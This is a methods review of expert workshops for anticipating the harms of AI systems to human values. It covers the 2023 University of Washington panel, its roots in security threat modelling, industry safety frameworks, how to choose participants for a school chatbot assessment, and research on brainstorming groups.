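# Expert Workshops for Identifying AI Risks to Human Values: How to Run, Code and Judge Them

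## What the method is and how it came from computer security

An expert workshop for identifying AI risks is a short, structured meeting in which a small group of specialists imagines how people might use a new AI system, whom it would affect and what could go wrong. The organisers sort the answers into themes and use them to argue that the system threatens certain human values. Researchers use the method when a technology is so new that there are few court cases and no accident statistics about it, and its users do not yet know what they will do with it.

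The method borrows from computer security, whose practitioners routinely imagine attacks on a system before they happen. One example is a workshop held at the University of Washington in March 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared. Cheong, Caliskan and Kohno (2023), in *Is the U.S. Legal System Ready for AI's Challenges to Human Values?*, used its results to choose the values against which they then tested American law.

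### The basic terms

Suppose a school gives its pupils a chatbot to help with homework. A use-case is a particular way someone uses a system for some purpose, such as a twelve-year-old asking the chatbot to improve an essay or a teacher having it draft a worksheet. The pupil and the teacher are direct stakeholders because they use the system. Indirect stakeholders are people who don't use the system but are affected by it, such as the pupil's parents, a brother the pupil mentions in a chat, and children at a poorer school across town that can't afford it.

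A value is something that people or societies consider good and worth protecting, such as privacy, autonomy or fairness. Cheong and colleagues take much the same definition from the sociologist Robin Williams and distinguish values from legal rights. A court can enforce a right, but someone who violates a value usually faces only other people's disapproval, unless the law also protects that value.

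A harm is a concrete bad effect on someone, and a risk is a harm that may happen. If the chatbot's owner leaks what the pupil wrote about trouble at home and classmates read it, the pupil's humiliation is the harm and privacy is the value at stake. Harms and values do not match one to one. The same leak might also damage the pupil's well-being or dignity, and people who agree that it was bad can disagree about which value it violated.

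Threat modelling is the security practice of listing, before an attack, what could go wrong with a system, who could cause it and who would suffer. Threat envisioning is a looser but still structured exercise in which people imagine threats or harms from a technology that may not yet exist or that few people use. For the school chatbot, threat modelling would cover who might want the pupils' chats and how they could get them. Threat envisioning could also include harms that involve no attacker, such as pupils never learning to build a paragraph on their own. The specialists who take part make up the expert panel.

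### What security analysts do

Most variants of threat modelling share a routine. Analysts first describe the system's parts, the points where data enters and leaves, and which parts trust which. They list the assets, meaning whatever is worth protecting, such as the pupils' chat records. They describe the adversaries' motives, skills and access, because a classmate who has glimpsed a password calls for different defences from a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee of the vendor. Then they go through the system part by part and ask how each adversary could reach each asset. Many use a checklist so that they don't stop at the first few ideas. STRIDE, which two Microsoft engineers drew up in 1999, covers six kinds of threat, including impersonating a user, tampering with data and putting a service out of action. Finally, the analysts rank the threats, usually by some mix of likelihood and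 damage, and decide which to defend against and which to accept.

They do all this before they have evidence of an attack, because waiting for evidence can mean waiting for a breach. An engineer can estimate how often a bridge bearing fails by counting past failures, since the wind does not target the weakest bolt, whereas attackers study a system and strike where its defences are poorest. A clean record may therefore mean only that nobody has tried a particular weakness yet. Changing a system is also much cheaper during design than after a million people depend on it.

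The argument from cost applies to AI systems with little change, but the argument from the adversary applies only where somebody means harm. A fraudster who clones voices looks for weak points as a burglar does, but nobody looks for ways to make a poor school district fall behind a rich one. The case for imagining such unintended harms early rests on the technology being new, so it weakens as people use the technology and a record builds up.

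### The University of Washington workshop

Inyoung Cheong is a legal scholar, Aylin Caliskan studies bias in language technology, and Tadayoshi Kohno works on computer security. They wanted to know whether U.S. law protects people from the harms of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. A legal analysis needs facts, and in early 2023 court cases had provided hardly any. So the three began by inventing facts, using a "computer security-like threat modeling-based process", as Cheong and colleagues call it on the project's web page.

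The session ran from noon to half past one on Thursday 2 March, according to the team's working page, *Expert Panel*. Ten people took part, with expertise in computer security, machine learning, natural language processing (the branch of computing that deals with human language) and law. Two of them, Cheong and Kohno, also co-wrote the study. The other eight were colleagues. *Envisioning Legal Mitigations for LLM-based Intentional and Unintentional Harms* (Cheong, Caliskan and Kohno, 2023), an extended abstract that came out before the full paper, thanks them by name.

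The organisers asked the group to identify four things:

- possible use-cases of generative AI
- the stakeholders it would affect
- the datasets that go into building it
- its expected impacts on those stakeholders or on society, under the headings "good", "bad" and "other"

The organisers defined these terms broadly in the instruction sheet. Stakeholders included users, non-users, companies, governments, vulnerable populations and other countries. Datasets meant the inputs to training, and impacts meant whatever happens as a result. Participants wrote their answers on sticky notes in two rounds. One round covered use-cases and stakeholders. The other covered datasets and impacts, and the organisers also wanted participants to think about incentives in that round. Each round allowed five to ten minutes for brainstorming, plus discussion, so brainstorming took ten to twenty of the ninety minutes.

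Two instructions probably strongly influenced the answers. The organisers told the group to "get as many different things on the board as possible". They also told participants to imagine a world without any technical or policy safeguards, and to write down a bad outcome even if they did not expect it to happen. The second instruction will be familiar to security analysts, because an analyst who trusts a defence too early never finds out what could happen if it fails. However, it means that the notes don't show whether their writers thought an outcome was nearly certain or close to impossible. Security analysts judge likelihood later, when they rank their threats, but the workshop procedure has no such step.

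The session produced more than a hundred use-case notes, which the team typed up on the working page under headings such as writing, programming, professional services, research, companionship, education, translation and law enforcement. Many describe things that people were already doing with ChatGPT that spring or would soon be doing, such as summarising articles, generating code, drafting legal documents and getting help with homework. Participants also thought of odder or more troubling uses, including automated defence attorneys, an interrogation assistant for police and immigration officers, an interview assistant for child protective services, conversations with dead relatives, a voice for pets, and an app to help teenagers trick their parents about where they are. About a dozen notes describe plain abuse, including scams, faked audio for phishing, terrorist propaganda, automated harassment,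 and interactive pornography that imitates a celebrity, a former partner or a stalking victim.

Many of the stakeholders that participants listed were connected with schools. They wrote down children, parents, teachers, tutors, students and school administrators, several of them more than once. The paper reports that the most common use-cases were services to help students with writing, creative work or programming. This is true only if general writing and coding tools count as tools for students, since most of the notes under writing and programming do not mention students. Otherwise, education is one large cluster among several, with about ten use-case notes, roughly as many as companionship and rather fewer than professional services.

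After the session, the authors sorted the common themes in the responses into five groups of values. These are fairness (including equal access to the technology), autonomy (people's freedom to decide for themselves), diversity (together with inclusion and equity), privacy (together with dignity), and physical and mental well-being.

### Where the five groups came from

Those five groups are at most partly the workshop's findings. None of the four questions asked about values, so the authors had to infer the values from notes about uses, people and consequences. They write that the workshop results, "combined with the findings from the literature and media", helped them identify the values at risk, but they do not say what each source contributed to each group.

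Participants supplied only a concern for each group, and the paper drew nearly everything else from the literature. Under fairness, the paper reports that participants feared for students who were already at a disadvantage, because access to the new tools and the skill to use them are both uneven. It adds its own speculation that wealthy districts will pull ahead because large models are expensive to run. Under autonomy, participants stressed that generative AI might polarise its users. The paper supports this with an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, in which a writing assistant with built-in opinions affected what people wrote and what they thought afterwards. Under diversity, participants worried about bias in the training data. The paper illustrates this with published tests of GPT-2, an early language model that completed a sentence about a man's job with "car salesman" and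 the matching sentence about a woman with "prostitute".

The authors mention no participants under privacy or well-being, and rely instead on news stories and published research. An Australian mayor threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to bribery. Snapchat offered a filter that displayed a user's speed, and critics blamed it for deaths and injuries among teenagers who raced each other. A man killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot about climate change. But the wall also held many notes relevant to these two groups, about therapy by chatbot, virtual romantic partners and sexual imitations of real people. The authors may have listed the two groups because of the panel, because of the news coverage, or because each made the other more convincing.

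The later versions of the study make it harder to trace what the participants said. In the 2023 paper, participants warn of AI "fanning the flames of hatred" between groups of users. The journal version, *Safeguarding human values* (Cheong, Caliskan and Kohno, 2024), uses the same phrase but cites published work for it instead of the participants. An appendix to Cheong's doctoral dissertation, *Collaborative Approaches to AI Governance* (2024), attributes the warning to the participants again.

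The list of values also changed between versions. The extended abstract gave autonomy, privacy, equality and democracy as examples. In the full paper, democracy became a topic under autonomy, and well-being got its own heading. The journal version adds that the selection is not exhaustive, that it deliberately omits intellectual property because others discuss it so often, and that it favours values that are hard to quantify. These may well be sensible choices for a law article, but a different team with the same sticky notes could have made others.

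To isolate what the workshop contributed, the authors would have needed to list beforehand the values they would have drawn from the literature and the news alone, then compare that list with the one they drew up afterwards. They report no such comparison. They did post the instructions and responses in a public GitHub repository, *LLM*, so a reader can check that a given concern was raised at the workshop, but not whether it would have reached the paper anyway. Two of the authors were on the panel, so some of the literature presumably informed the discussion from the start.

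### The line of descent

Cheong and colleagues write that a threat-envisioning exercise from computer security research guided their workshop. In the full paper, they cite one source for the exercise, Owens, Gunawan and colleagues (2022), *Exploring Deceptive Design Patterns in Voice Interfaces*. In the extended abstract, they cite both that study and an older one, Hiniker, Hong and colleagues (2016), *MyTime*.

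Citations alone are an unreliable guide to where the method came from, so it is safer to look at what the earlier teams did. To support brainstorming, Cheong and colleagues cite three works, one of which proposes a way of solving systems of equations. They also record on the project page that they removed two of the 178 citations in the first versions of the paper, after readers or colleagues pointed out that the cited publications did not exist.

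Owens and colleagues studied deceptive design, the interface tricks that steer users into choices that benefit a company at the users' expense. Their opening example is a voice assistant that lets people subscribe to a service by speaking but sends them to a website to cancel. To find other tricks that voice assistants might make possible, the six authors served as their own expert panel. Three of them brainstormed real and imaginary examples, and the team used these to identify six properties of voice interfaces that a designer could exploit. One property is volume. An assistant can read out the benefits of a membership at normal volume and then mumble the words that would cancel it.

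All six authors then took a list of eighteen deceptive patterns from a report by the French data protection authority and invented spoken versions. They also looked for a seventh property and found none. Finally, they sorted the examples by whether speech made the trick worse than it would be on a screen, and kept the clearest ones for a user survey.

The company whose design works against its customers is something like an attacker in this exercise. But Owens and colleagues allow that such designs can come from bad habits or technical constraints as well as from intent, and they describe no step in which anyone set out the designer's motives or resources. They call the exercise collaborative design brainstorming, not threat modelling, and say they based it on work by Hiniker and others.

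That work is almost certainly *MyTime*. Cheong and colleagues cite it alongside Owens and colleagues, and it includes a step with the same name, an "Expert Panel Exercise". Hiniker and colleagues wanted to help people cut down on phone use they regret, which has nothing to do with attacks. They asked five volunteer designers, only one of whom was an expert in changing behaviour, to think of as many tools as they could, and the designers came up with 100. One tool would lock certain apps each day until the phone's owner had walked 10,000 steps. Another would drain the battery faster whenever the owner opened an app they had labelled as distracting. The researchers then sorted the ideas by affinity diagramming, which means moving similar notes together until groups emerge, and finished with eight categories, including reward, punishment, mindfulness and social support.

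The Washington workshop is very similar. In both, a small group answers a broad prompt, the organisers want quantity, and the researchers look for themes afterwards. But participants imagined remedies in 2016, tricks in 2022, and uses, people and consequences in 2023. The link to security is largely through Kohno, who co-authored all three papers and helped create the Security Cards, a deck of prompts for thinking about attackers.

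### How much of it is threat modelling

Setting the routine of a security analyst beside the procedure of the 2023 workshop gives a rough measure of the inheritance.

| What a threat modeller works out | What the workshop asked for |
|---|---|
| How the system is built | Only its training data; the "system" was any large language generator, present or future |
| What is worth protecting | Nothing; the authors named the values later |
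| Who would suffer | Stakeholders, including people who never use the system |
| Who might attack, why, and with what means | Nothing, though some participants listed abusive uses |
| How an attack would unfold | Impacts, without the steps that lead to them |
| Which defences exist | Participants assumed that there were none |
| Which threats matter most | Nothing |

On this comparison, the procedure is almost entirely design brainstorming. It takes from computer security the practice of looking for problems early, assuming that safeguards are missing, and writing down bad outcomes whether or not participants believe they will happen. "Security-like" is a fair description, but the workshop is not a full threat model because it includes no adversaries, attack paths or ranking.

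Giving attackers little attention may be no great loss in a study of human values, because several of the paper's concerns involve no attacker. Pupils could miss out on a good tutor, or a lonely man could grow dependent on a chatbot, without anyone plotting against them. A panel focused on adversaries might have missed both concerns. However, the abusive uses that participants listed are mostly labels of a few words, such as "Spam/scams", with no detail about who would do it or how. The authors gave attackers proper attention only later, when they wrote five legal scenarios (short stories in which the use of a system leads to harm) and made sure to include malicious actors as well as well-meaning ones.

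## Setting the scope and choosing the participants

Before the workshop, the organisers have to decide what the results are for, how to describe the system and whom to invite. The Washington team wanted facts for a law article, described the system broadly enough to cover almost any large language generator, and invited mostly colleagues. A company or school district with a decision to make would probably make all three choices differently.

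### What the results are for

A research team can publish a long, unranked list of concerns if the list interests its readers. A company assessing a product before launch needs a list of harms it can act on, perhaps by changing a setting or turning away a kind of customer, ranked by which to deal with first. A developer writing a safety framework has even narrower needs, because the framework is a public policy that states which catastrophic risks the company will test its most advanced models for and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

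In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta promises to hold workshops where experts, including outsiders where relevant, identify new catastrophic outcomes or new ways of reaching them. Meta then designs tests for whatever they find. Meta (2026) announced this version in April, and Meta (2025) made the same promise, word for word, in the previous version.

The earlier version also set four conditions for including a risk. Meta had to be able to trace a causal path to the outcome and simulate part of it, the outcome had to be catastrophic, it had to be impossible to bring about with existing tools, and its effects had to be immediate or irreversible. Most of the Washington panel's concerns would not meet these conditions. For example, pupils who never learn to build a paragraph suffer a serious loss, but it happens slowly and a good school can remedy it. Meta deals with such risks elsewhere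 in its governance work, so their omission from the framework is deliberate. Even so, organizers who hope a values workshop will inform a safety framework can expect most of the notes to fall outside it.

Threat modelling for these frameworks also tends to start from a severe harm and work backward, whereas the Washington participants began with everyday uses and asked what might follow. *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, reports that most frameworks describe exercises that map the paths from a model to a severe outcome. For cyber risks, the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises analysts to begin with the worst cases and look for precedents such as the NotPetya attack. Working back from a catastrophe gives a detailed account of a harm that somebody has already thought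 of, but starting from uses is more likely to turn up one that nobody had in mind, along with many trivial ones.

The companies' promises are hard to evaluate. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On identifying previously unknown kinds of risk, every company scored between 0% and 10%. Meta's earlier framework had already promised workshops to find new catastrophic outcomes, but the criterion is mainly about open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe the model itself for surprises. Meta also leaves the format of its workshops open, so the promise commits it to little. Stelling and colleagues graded only what the companies had written in their frameworks, so the scores don't show how many workshops Meta has held or what came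 out of them.

### What the rules ask for

In the European Union, the relevant text is the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers can rely on the chapter to comply with the AI Act's duties for models with "systemic risk" (European Commission, 2025). These are the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that only five to fifteen companies would have these duties.

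A company that signs the code agrees to list risks that could stem from its model, pick out the systemic ones, add several that the code specifies, and write scenarios for each. It also has to gather background information, for which the code offers eight example methods. These include literature reviews, web searches, expert interviews or panels, and consultation with lay people, including vulnerable groups, through interviews, surveys or community meetings. Since these are only examples, a company could probably comply without holding an expert workshop.

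The United States has no comparable federal law. The closest equivalent is the voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is revising it, and in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The Washington study included diversity among its chosen values. Organisers who take their starting categories from the revised framework should therefore check what NIST has removed.

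Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026) point out in *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* that citizens and vulnerable groups have no binding role under the EU's AI Act or the US NIST framework, which leaves companies to settle conflicts between values. In practice, the workshop's organisers decide whom to consult.

### Describing the system

Participants can only imagine harms from the system they think they are discussing. If the organisers name a product, participants can discuss details such as who reads the chats, how long the vendor keeps them, and whether a twelve-year-old can get round the age check. But they will tend to miss harms that build up across many products. For example, a homework chatbot that nudges pupils towards the same essay structure does little damage by itself, but could do more if chatbots like it were used across a whole country. Findings about a named product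 also date quickly, because the vendor can change it within a month.

A workshop about a class of systems, such as "generative AI", covers more cases than one about a specific system, and its findings take longer to become outdated. But it leaves out the design choices that often determine whether a harm occurs. For example, a sticky note that reads "privacy" describes a different risk if a chatbot deletes its chats overnight than if it forwards them to a teacher.

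General-purpose systems are also hard to scope because they have no set purpose. In *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) argue that conventional risk assessment struggles with them because assessors do not know which uses, people or values to start from. They asked 106 Americans to write short stories about the future impact of personal chatbots. They first told the writers about the technology's abilities and limits and showed them ChatGPT's start page. Each story needed a time, a place and characters with motives, so the writers supplied uses and settings that the researchers could not have listed in advance.

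The organisers can also describe a future capability, such as carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish without human help. Meta runs such exercises to judge whether models with new capabilities may pose new risks. This approach lets participants think beyond today's products. But a capability alone has no price, customers or terms of service, so participants have to invent these details, and each may imagine a different system without noticing.

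A legal category can be a poor boundary for a workshop's scope. The EU code applies to models, not to the finished systems that people use, although its signatories accept that they should consider the software likely to surround a model. The AI Act classes some tools for researching and applying the law as high-risk when judges use them, but not when lawyers or citizens do. Kieslich and colleagues question that distinction because their participants also expected problems when lawyers and citizens use these tools, which a workshop limited to the Act's high-risk category would have missed.

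The Frontier Model Forum recommends that analysts of cyber risk write down their assumptions before they list scenarios. These include the tools and skills an attack requires, the range of attackers from novices to well-organised hacking groups, the weaknesses in scope and the attackers' intentions. A values workshop needs a similar document that covers attackers in less detail and users in more. It should specify who will use the system, where, over what period and with which safeguards. Participants should receive it before they arrive.

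### Experts and the people affected

Experts know things that other people can't be expected to guess. An engineer can judge which of a model's current limits will probably be gone in a year. A lawyer knows whether a school has a duty to report what a pupil tells a chatbot, and a security analyst knows what criminals do with stolen records. Meta notes that for certain catastrophic risks it has to work with government officials, who have the specific knowledge required.

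Experts often share a background and, with it, assumptions about who the user is. Slupska, Dawson Duckworth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Participatory Threat Modelling* that most threat models of the smart home leave out a current or former partner as the attacker. That threat is not technically subtle, so the analysts presumably missed it because they had a different household in mind.

Slupska and colleagues ran eight workshops to hear about threats from members of the public, with ten to twelve people in each and about 90 in all. They asked participants what they wanted to protect online and what made them feel threatened, then helped them change their settings. Participants mentioned passwords and online banking, but many worried more about their reputations and relationships. One feared public shaming more than theft. A trans participant lived in a country that does not let people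 change their names to match their gender, so every bank transfer showed their old legal name and might expose them, even if the bank's security was flawless.

The organisers acknowledge that recruitment shaped these findings. They advertised on noticeboards, on social media and in newsletters, and worked with groups including Extinction Rebellion Oxford and Victims of Image Crime. About two thirds of those who gave their gender were women, and participants tended to be well educated and fairly comfortable with technology. No panel of experts answered the same questions. The study therefore shows that members of the public raise threats that standard models omit, but it does not show that experts would have missed those threats if asked about feeling unsafe instead of about systems.

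Slupska's workshops belong to a wider practice called human-centred threat modelling. *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* (Usman, Zou and Zappala, 2025) defines it as identifying how individuals or communities perceive, navigate and manage risks to themselves. Participants are treated as the experts on their own risks, whereas in ordinary threat modelling the expert is the engineer. The threats depend on a person's circumstances, rather than being general enough to fit a checklist such as STRIDE. Researchers also ask how people already protect themselves and what gets in their way. Usman and colleagues interviewed 23 researchers who do this work and found no fixed procedure. The interviewees stressed the need for long groundwork before anyone asks about threats, and they described emotional strain and ethical dilemmas, all of which are hard to fit into a ninety-minute session.

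Personal experience is also a limited guide to new technology. A woman whose former partner tracked her phone can probably tell at once what he would do with a smart lock, but nobody in 2023 had grown up with a chatbot tutor. Affected people are better guides than experts to harms that resemble something they have lived through. On other harms, they are guessing much as the experts are, and they know less about what the technology may soon do. For a new AI system, this is a good reason to invite affected people alongside experts rather than in place of them.

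### Legal professionals and citizens compared

In their 2026 study, Kieslich and colleagues gave experts and non-experts the same task. In the spring of 2025 they recruited 100 people through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in online studies. Half lived in the EU and half in the United States, and each half had 25 legal professionals and 25 citizens. Everyone wrote a fictional story, set five years ahead, about generative AI in a legal dispute. They had to spend at least 25 minutes on it and earned ten euros or the equivalent.

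The researchers ran every story through a detector of AI-written text. They contacted the writers whose stories scored above 80% and asked them to withdraw if the detector was right. This removed nineteen stories, and they collected more until each group had 25.

The first author then labelled the uses, risks and benefits in the stories, and the team discussed the labels. The totals below are the number of stories that touch each broad category, such as "legal research" or "justice-related risks", so one story can count in several categories.

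| Group (25 stories each) | Uses | Risks | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU legal professionals | 41 | 30 | 23 |
| EU citizens | 30 | 23 | 14 |
| US legal professionals | 53 | 21 | 25 |
| US citizens | 36 | 27 | 27 |

Professionals imagined a wider range of uses than citizens did, with 94 mentions compared with 66. Six professionals in each region wrote about case management (office work such as assigning cases and translating files). No citizen mentioned it, presumably because clients rarely see this work.

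Expertise made no such difference to the number of risks. Professionals mentioned 51 in total and citizens 50. European professionals named more risks than European citizens, while American professionals named fewer than American citizens. European citizens mentioned slightly fewer risks than American citizens and far fewer benefits, so Kieslich and colleagues' description of EU citizens as more critical is true of the balance between risks and benefits, but not of the number of risks.

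The groups differed more in which risks they chose. All four worried most about failures of the technology, chiefly errors such as wrong advice. Professionals wrote somewhat more about economic harms such as lost jobs and reputations. Citizens, particularly in Europe, wrote more about losing human contact and trusting the machine too much. Some participants also described harms to the other group. One American professional described a paralegal who relies on an AI summary of a client's asylum claim without noticing what it left out, and the client loses the case. One European citizen wrote about damage to lawyers' reputations.

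These are small differences in small samples, and the researchers ran no significance tests. "Legal professional" covered anyone who had told Prolific that they worked in the legal sector or in a legal function, so the group could include a law firm's office manager as well as a judge. Everyone also wrote alone, so the study doesn't show what happens when a lawyer and a client work together and the client defers to the lawyer. The useful result for choosing participants is that insiders extend the list of uses, while outsiders change the mix of risks without making the list of risks much longer.

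### How many people, and whether authors may join

Panels for these workshops are small, usually with five to twelve people. That range probably reflects practical limits, such as how many people fit around a table, more than any theory. In half an hour of discussion, ten people get three minutes each and twenty get ninety seconds, so running a second group is usually more useful than enlarging the first. The second group will also catch some of what the first missed. When a field is especially important, two people from it are better than one. If a panel has only one lawyer, for example, nobody will challenge that lawyer's mistakes about the law.

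Nobody seems to have measured how it affects the results when authors sit on their own panel, as they did in Washington and in the work by Owens and colleagues. Authors understand the question, need no payment and can explain later what a three-word note meant. But they also know what the article needs, and they later decide which notes, including their own, amount to a theme. Colleagues may hesitate to contradict the professor who invited them. The problem is smaller when somebody else judges the output, as when Owens and colleagues put their examples into a user survey.

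Organisers can influence a session even if they write no notes themselves. Slupska and colleagues opened each workshop by describing their own backgrounds and motives to put people at ease, and they acknowledge that this may have affected what participants thought. Usman and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk from interviewing researchers in their own field.

As a reasonable compromise, authors can write their ideas on marked notes before the session and keep them off the wall until the others have finished. They can then report which themes remain when their own notes are excluded. An author who takes part fully should leave the coding to someone else.

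### A participant list for a school chatbot

Suppose a school district is deciding whether to buy a homework chatbot for pupils aged eleven to fourteen. The vendor has built it on a general-purpose model, stores the chats for a year and lets teachers read them. The district wants an assessment it can use to renegotiate the contract or decline to buy. The scope is therefore the chatbot's first two years in these schools, both with the vendor's safeguards working and with them failing. The organisers might fill ten seats as follows.

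| Participant | Reason |
|---|---|
| Two classroom teachers, one from a well-equipped school and one from a poor one | They know how pupils really do their homework, and the two schools may use the chatbot quite differently |
| A teacher of pupils who are new to English | The chatbot may misread these pupils more often, and they may find its mistakes harder to spot |
| A school counsellor | Pupils will tell the chatbot about trouble at home, and a counsellor knows what happens once an adult finds out |
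| A school IT administrator | This person knows who shares passwords and which accounts stay open after a pupil leaves |
| A security specialist who has worked on bullying or domestic abuse | The likeliest attacker is a classmate, or a parent in a custody dispute |
| A machine-learning engineer from outside the vendor | Someone has to judge which faults the next model will probably fix, without a stake in the sale |
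| A lawyer who works on education and children's data | The district has duties to report some disclosures and limits on what it may store |
| A researcher who studies how children learn to write | Slow losses of skill do not show up in any single lesson |
| A nineteen-year-old who used chatbots at school | The experience is recent, and no teacher will be marking this person's work |

The pupils need sessions of their own, perhaps two groups of six, with no teachers or parents in the room. A child who is afraid of what a parent might read is unlikely to say so in front of a parent. The organisers should recruit through libraries and youth clubs as well as schools, and should look for pupils without a computer at home, because otherwise keen users will take most of the places. In their chatbot study, Kieslich and colleagues cite surveys in which the people whom AI might harm most, such as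 those on low incomes, are the least likely to engage with it. Pupils should be free to skip any question, and they need an adult to turn to if the discussion upsets them. Asking a language model to play the pupils would be far easier, but a model has no experience of being a pupil. Parents should have a separate session too, with an interpreter if they need one.

The vendor's engineer should present the product, answer questions and leave. Kieslich and colleagues also cite research in which developers were too optimistic about their own systems, even ones that performed rather badly. Teachers may also speak less freely in front of someone who hopes to sell to them. The official who will sign the contract should stay away for a similar reason.

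Some people are still left out of the workshop, such as the brother whom a pupil mentions in a chat, or the children in a neighbouring district that can't afford the product. The organisers can ask the counsellor to write a few notes on the brother's behalf. This is a poor substitute for including him, but better than not considering him at all.

If the district can't afford all of this, it should give up the lawyer's and the engineer's seats before it gives up the pupils' sessions. A lawyer or an engineer can correct the finished list a week later, but it is much harder to add something that only a pupil would have thought of.

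## Running the session: questions, cards and group process

Once the organisers have chosen the participants and written down the scope, they need a timetable. The two-hour timetable below is for the ten adults assessing the school chatbot. The Washington session took 90 minutes. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) allowed 105 minutes for groups of four to seven, who also had to propose remedies.

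| Minutes | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Describe the system | The facilitator goes through a one-page description and participants ask questions |
| 10–20 | List stakeholders | Four minutes of silent writing, then people take turns to read out their notes |
| 20–40 | Imagine uses | Eight minutes of silent writing, then reading out |
| 40–55 | Imagine harms | Silent writing, with five minutes each for well-meant, careless and malicious causes |
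| 55–65 | Break | The organisers put the harms on the wall and participants read them |
| 65–80 | Look for attackers | Two groups of five work with the Security Cards |
| 80–110 | Discuss the wall | Participants explain, challenge and add to the notes |
| 110–120 | Write again | Silent writing, for ideas that the discussion prompted |

Participants list stakeholders before uses because it is easier to imagine a use with a person in mind. Someone who has just written "girl who shares her mother's phone" may then think of her doing homework late at night while her mother's messages pop up on the screen. The facilitator should ask what people will really do with the chatbot, including things the vendor never intended.

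Reading notes aloud works for stakeholders and uses but takes too long for harms. If ten people write six notes each about uses, reading them all aloud at ten seconds per note takes ten minutes. There may be well over a hundred notes about harms, so participants read those on the wall.

Each idea needs its own note, because the organisers will later sort the notes into groups, and a note with two ideas would belong in two of them. A harm note should say who suffers and how. Govers and colleagues told their participants that "mental health" was too vague for a developer to act on, but that a sycophantic relationship with the chatbot was specific enough. For the school, a note should say something like "supply teacher reads what a girl wrote about her father's drinking" rather than "privacy".

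Participants can also add two marks to each note. One is a number that identifies the writer, so that the organisers can tell whether five people raised a harm independently or one person raised it five times. The other is a letter showing whether the writer expects the harm, thinks it possible or finds it far-fetched. The letter takes a second to add and records a judgement that the Washington notes lacked.

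### Why participants write before they talk

The silent writing has better experimental support than anything else in the timetable. Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming, claimed that people think of twice as many ideas in a group as they do alone. Psychologists tested this by comparing real groups with "nominal" ones, in which people work alone and the researchers pool their ideas, counting duplicates once. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them. The other four, which all used pairs, found no difference.

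Diehl and Stroebe ran four more experiments to find out why. In one, 48 German schoolboys had fifteen minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign "guest workers", either alone or in groups of four. Some expected individual assessment. Others expected joint assessment, which might tempt them to leave the work to the rest. With individual assessment, real groups averaged 32 different ideas and nominal groups 84. With joint assessment, the averages were 24 and 65. Working alone or together accounted for 83% of the variance in the number of ideas, and the type of assessment for only 8%. Each condition had only three groups, but the difference was large enough to be statistically significant.

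The most informative experiment tested production blocking, which is having to wait for a turn to speak in a conversation. Sixty psychology students suggested ways to reduce unemployment. Some sat in separate rooms, where lights showed when another member of their group of four was speaking, and they could speak only when nobody else was.

| Condition | Average number of different ideas from four people |
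|---|---|
| Talking together in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing one another | 38 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, not hearing one another | 46 |
| Separate rooms, free to ignore the lights | 103 |
| Separate rooms, no lights | 106 |

Waiting for a turn cut the number of ideas by half or more, even among people who couldn't hear the others. Lack of time probably doesn't explain this, since the real groups talked for only 73% of the session. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in mind, so waiting to voice one keeps them from developing the next. They also suggest that someone alone in a room feels more obliged to keep going.

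Fear of judgement reduces output too. In another of the experiments, students working alone averaged about 47 ideas per topic under ordinary conditions, but about 26 if they believed that judges were listening behind a mirror or that other students would watch a recording. Diehl and Stroebe doubt that this fear explains much of the gap between groups and individuals, although they checked this with only two groups in each condition. It may matter more on an expert panel, where members have better reason to believe that the others are experts. In an older study they describe, groups produced the fewest ideas when the researchers told each member that all the others were experienced brainstormers.

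Psychologists who combined the published experiments found that groups produced fewer and worse ideas, especially in larger groups and when an experimenter stayed in the room. Some attributed the loss more to social pressure than to blocking, but others replied that comparing studies after the fact cannot overturn experiments that manipulated blocking directly. Organisers don't have to settle this, because silent writing removes the wait to speak and, if the notes carry numbers instead of names, much of the embarrassment.

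Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel (2010) review three decades of research on brainstorming groups in *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* and conclude that other people's ideas can stimulate new ones once nobody has to wait to speak. This is why participants read the wall and get a last round of writing.

### What discussion is for

The number of ideas people produce is a better guide to quality than one might expect. In the schoolboys' experiment, it correlated at 0.82 with the number of good ideas, those that raters judged both original and feasible. *Does quantity generate quality?* (2005) reports a correlation of 0.89 between quantity and quality across 69 groups. But the schoolboys' average idea was no better when they worked alone. Working alone gave them more good ideas because it gave them more ideas of every kind, so someone still has to pick out the good ones.

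The participants in the experiments were also students who knew roughly the same things. A lawyer and a school counsellor know different things, so together they can identify a harm that neither would have written down alone. For example, the lawyer may mention that the school has to report certain disclosures, and the counsellor may reply that pupils will stop confiding in anyone once they find out.

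Discussion also helps a team reach a shared understanding of a problem. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, in *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, combined 72 studies of nearly 4,800 groups and found that teams that shared more information tended to perform better, be more cohesive and integrate their knowledge better. Govers and colleagues argue that a team comes to understand consequences by thinking them through, which is one reason they prefer AI to organise ideas rather than supply them. Some practitioners treat agreement as a goal in itself. The Digital Defense Fund's *Threat Modeling with Painter's Tape and Sticky Notes*, for example, offers an exercise intended partly to build a team's support for its digital security priorities.

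This is a good argument for discussion, but the discussion doesn't have to come first. Diehl and Stroebe recommend that people develop ideas alone and then meet to discuss and evaluate them. A district that skipped the meeting would probably get a longer list for its money, but its teachers and IT administrator would learn little from each other.

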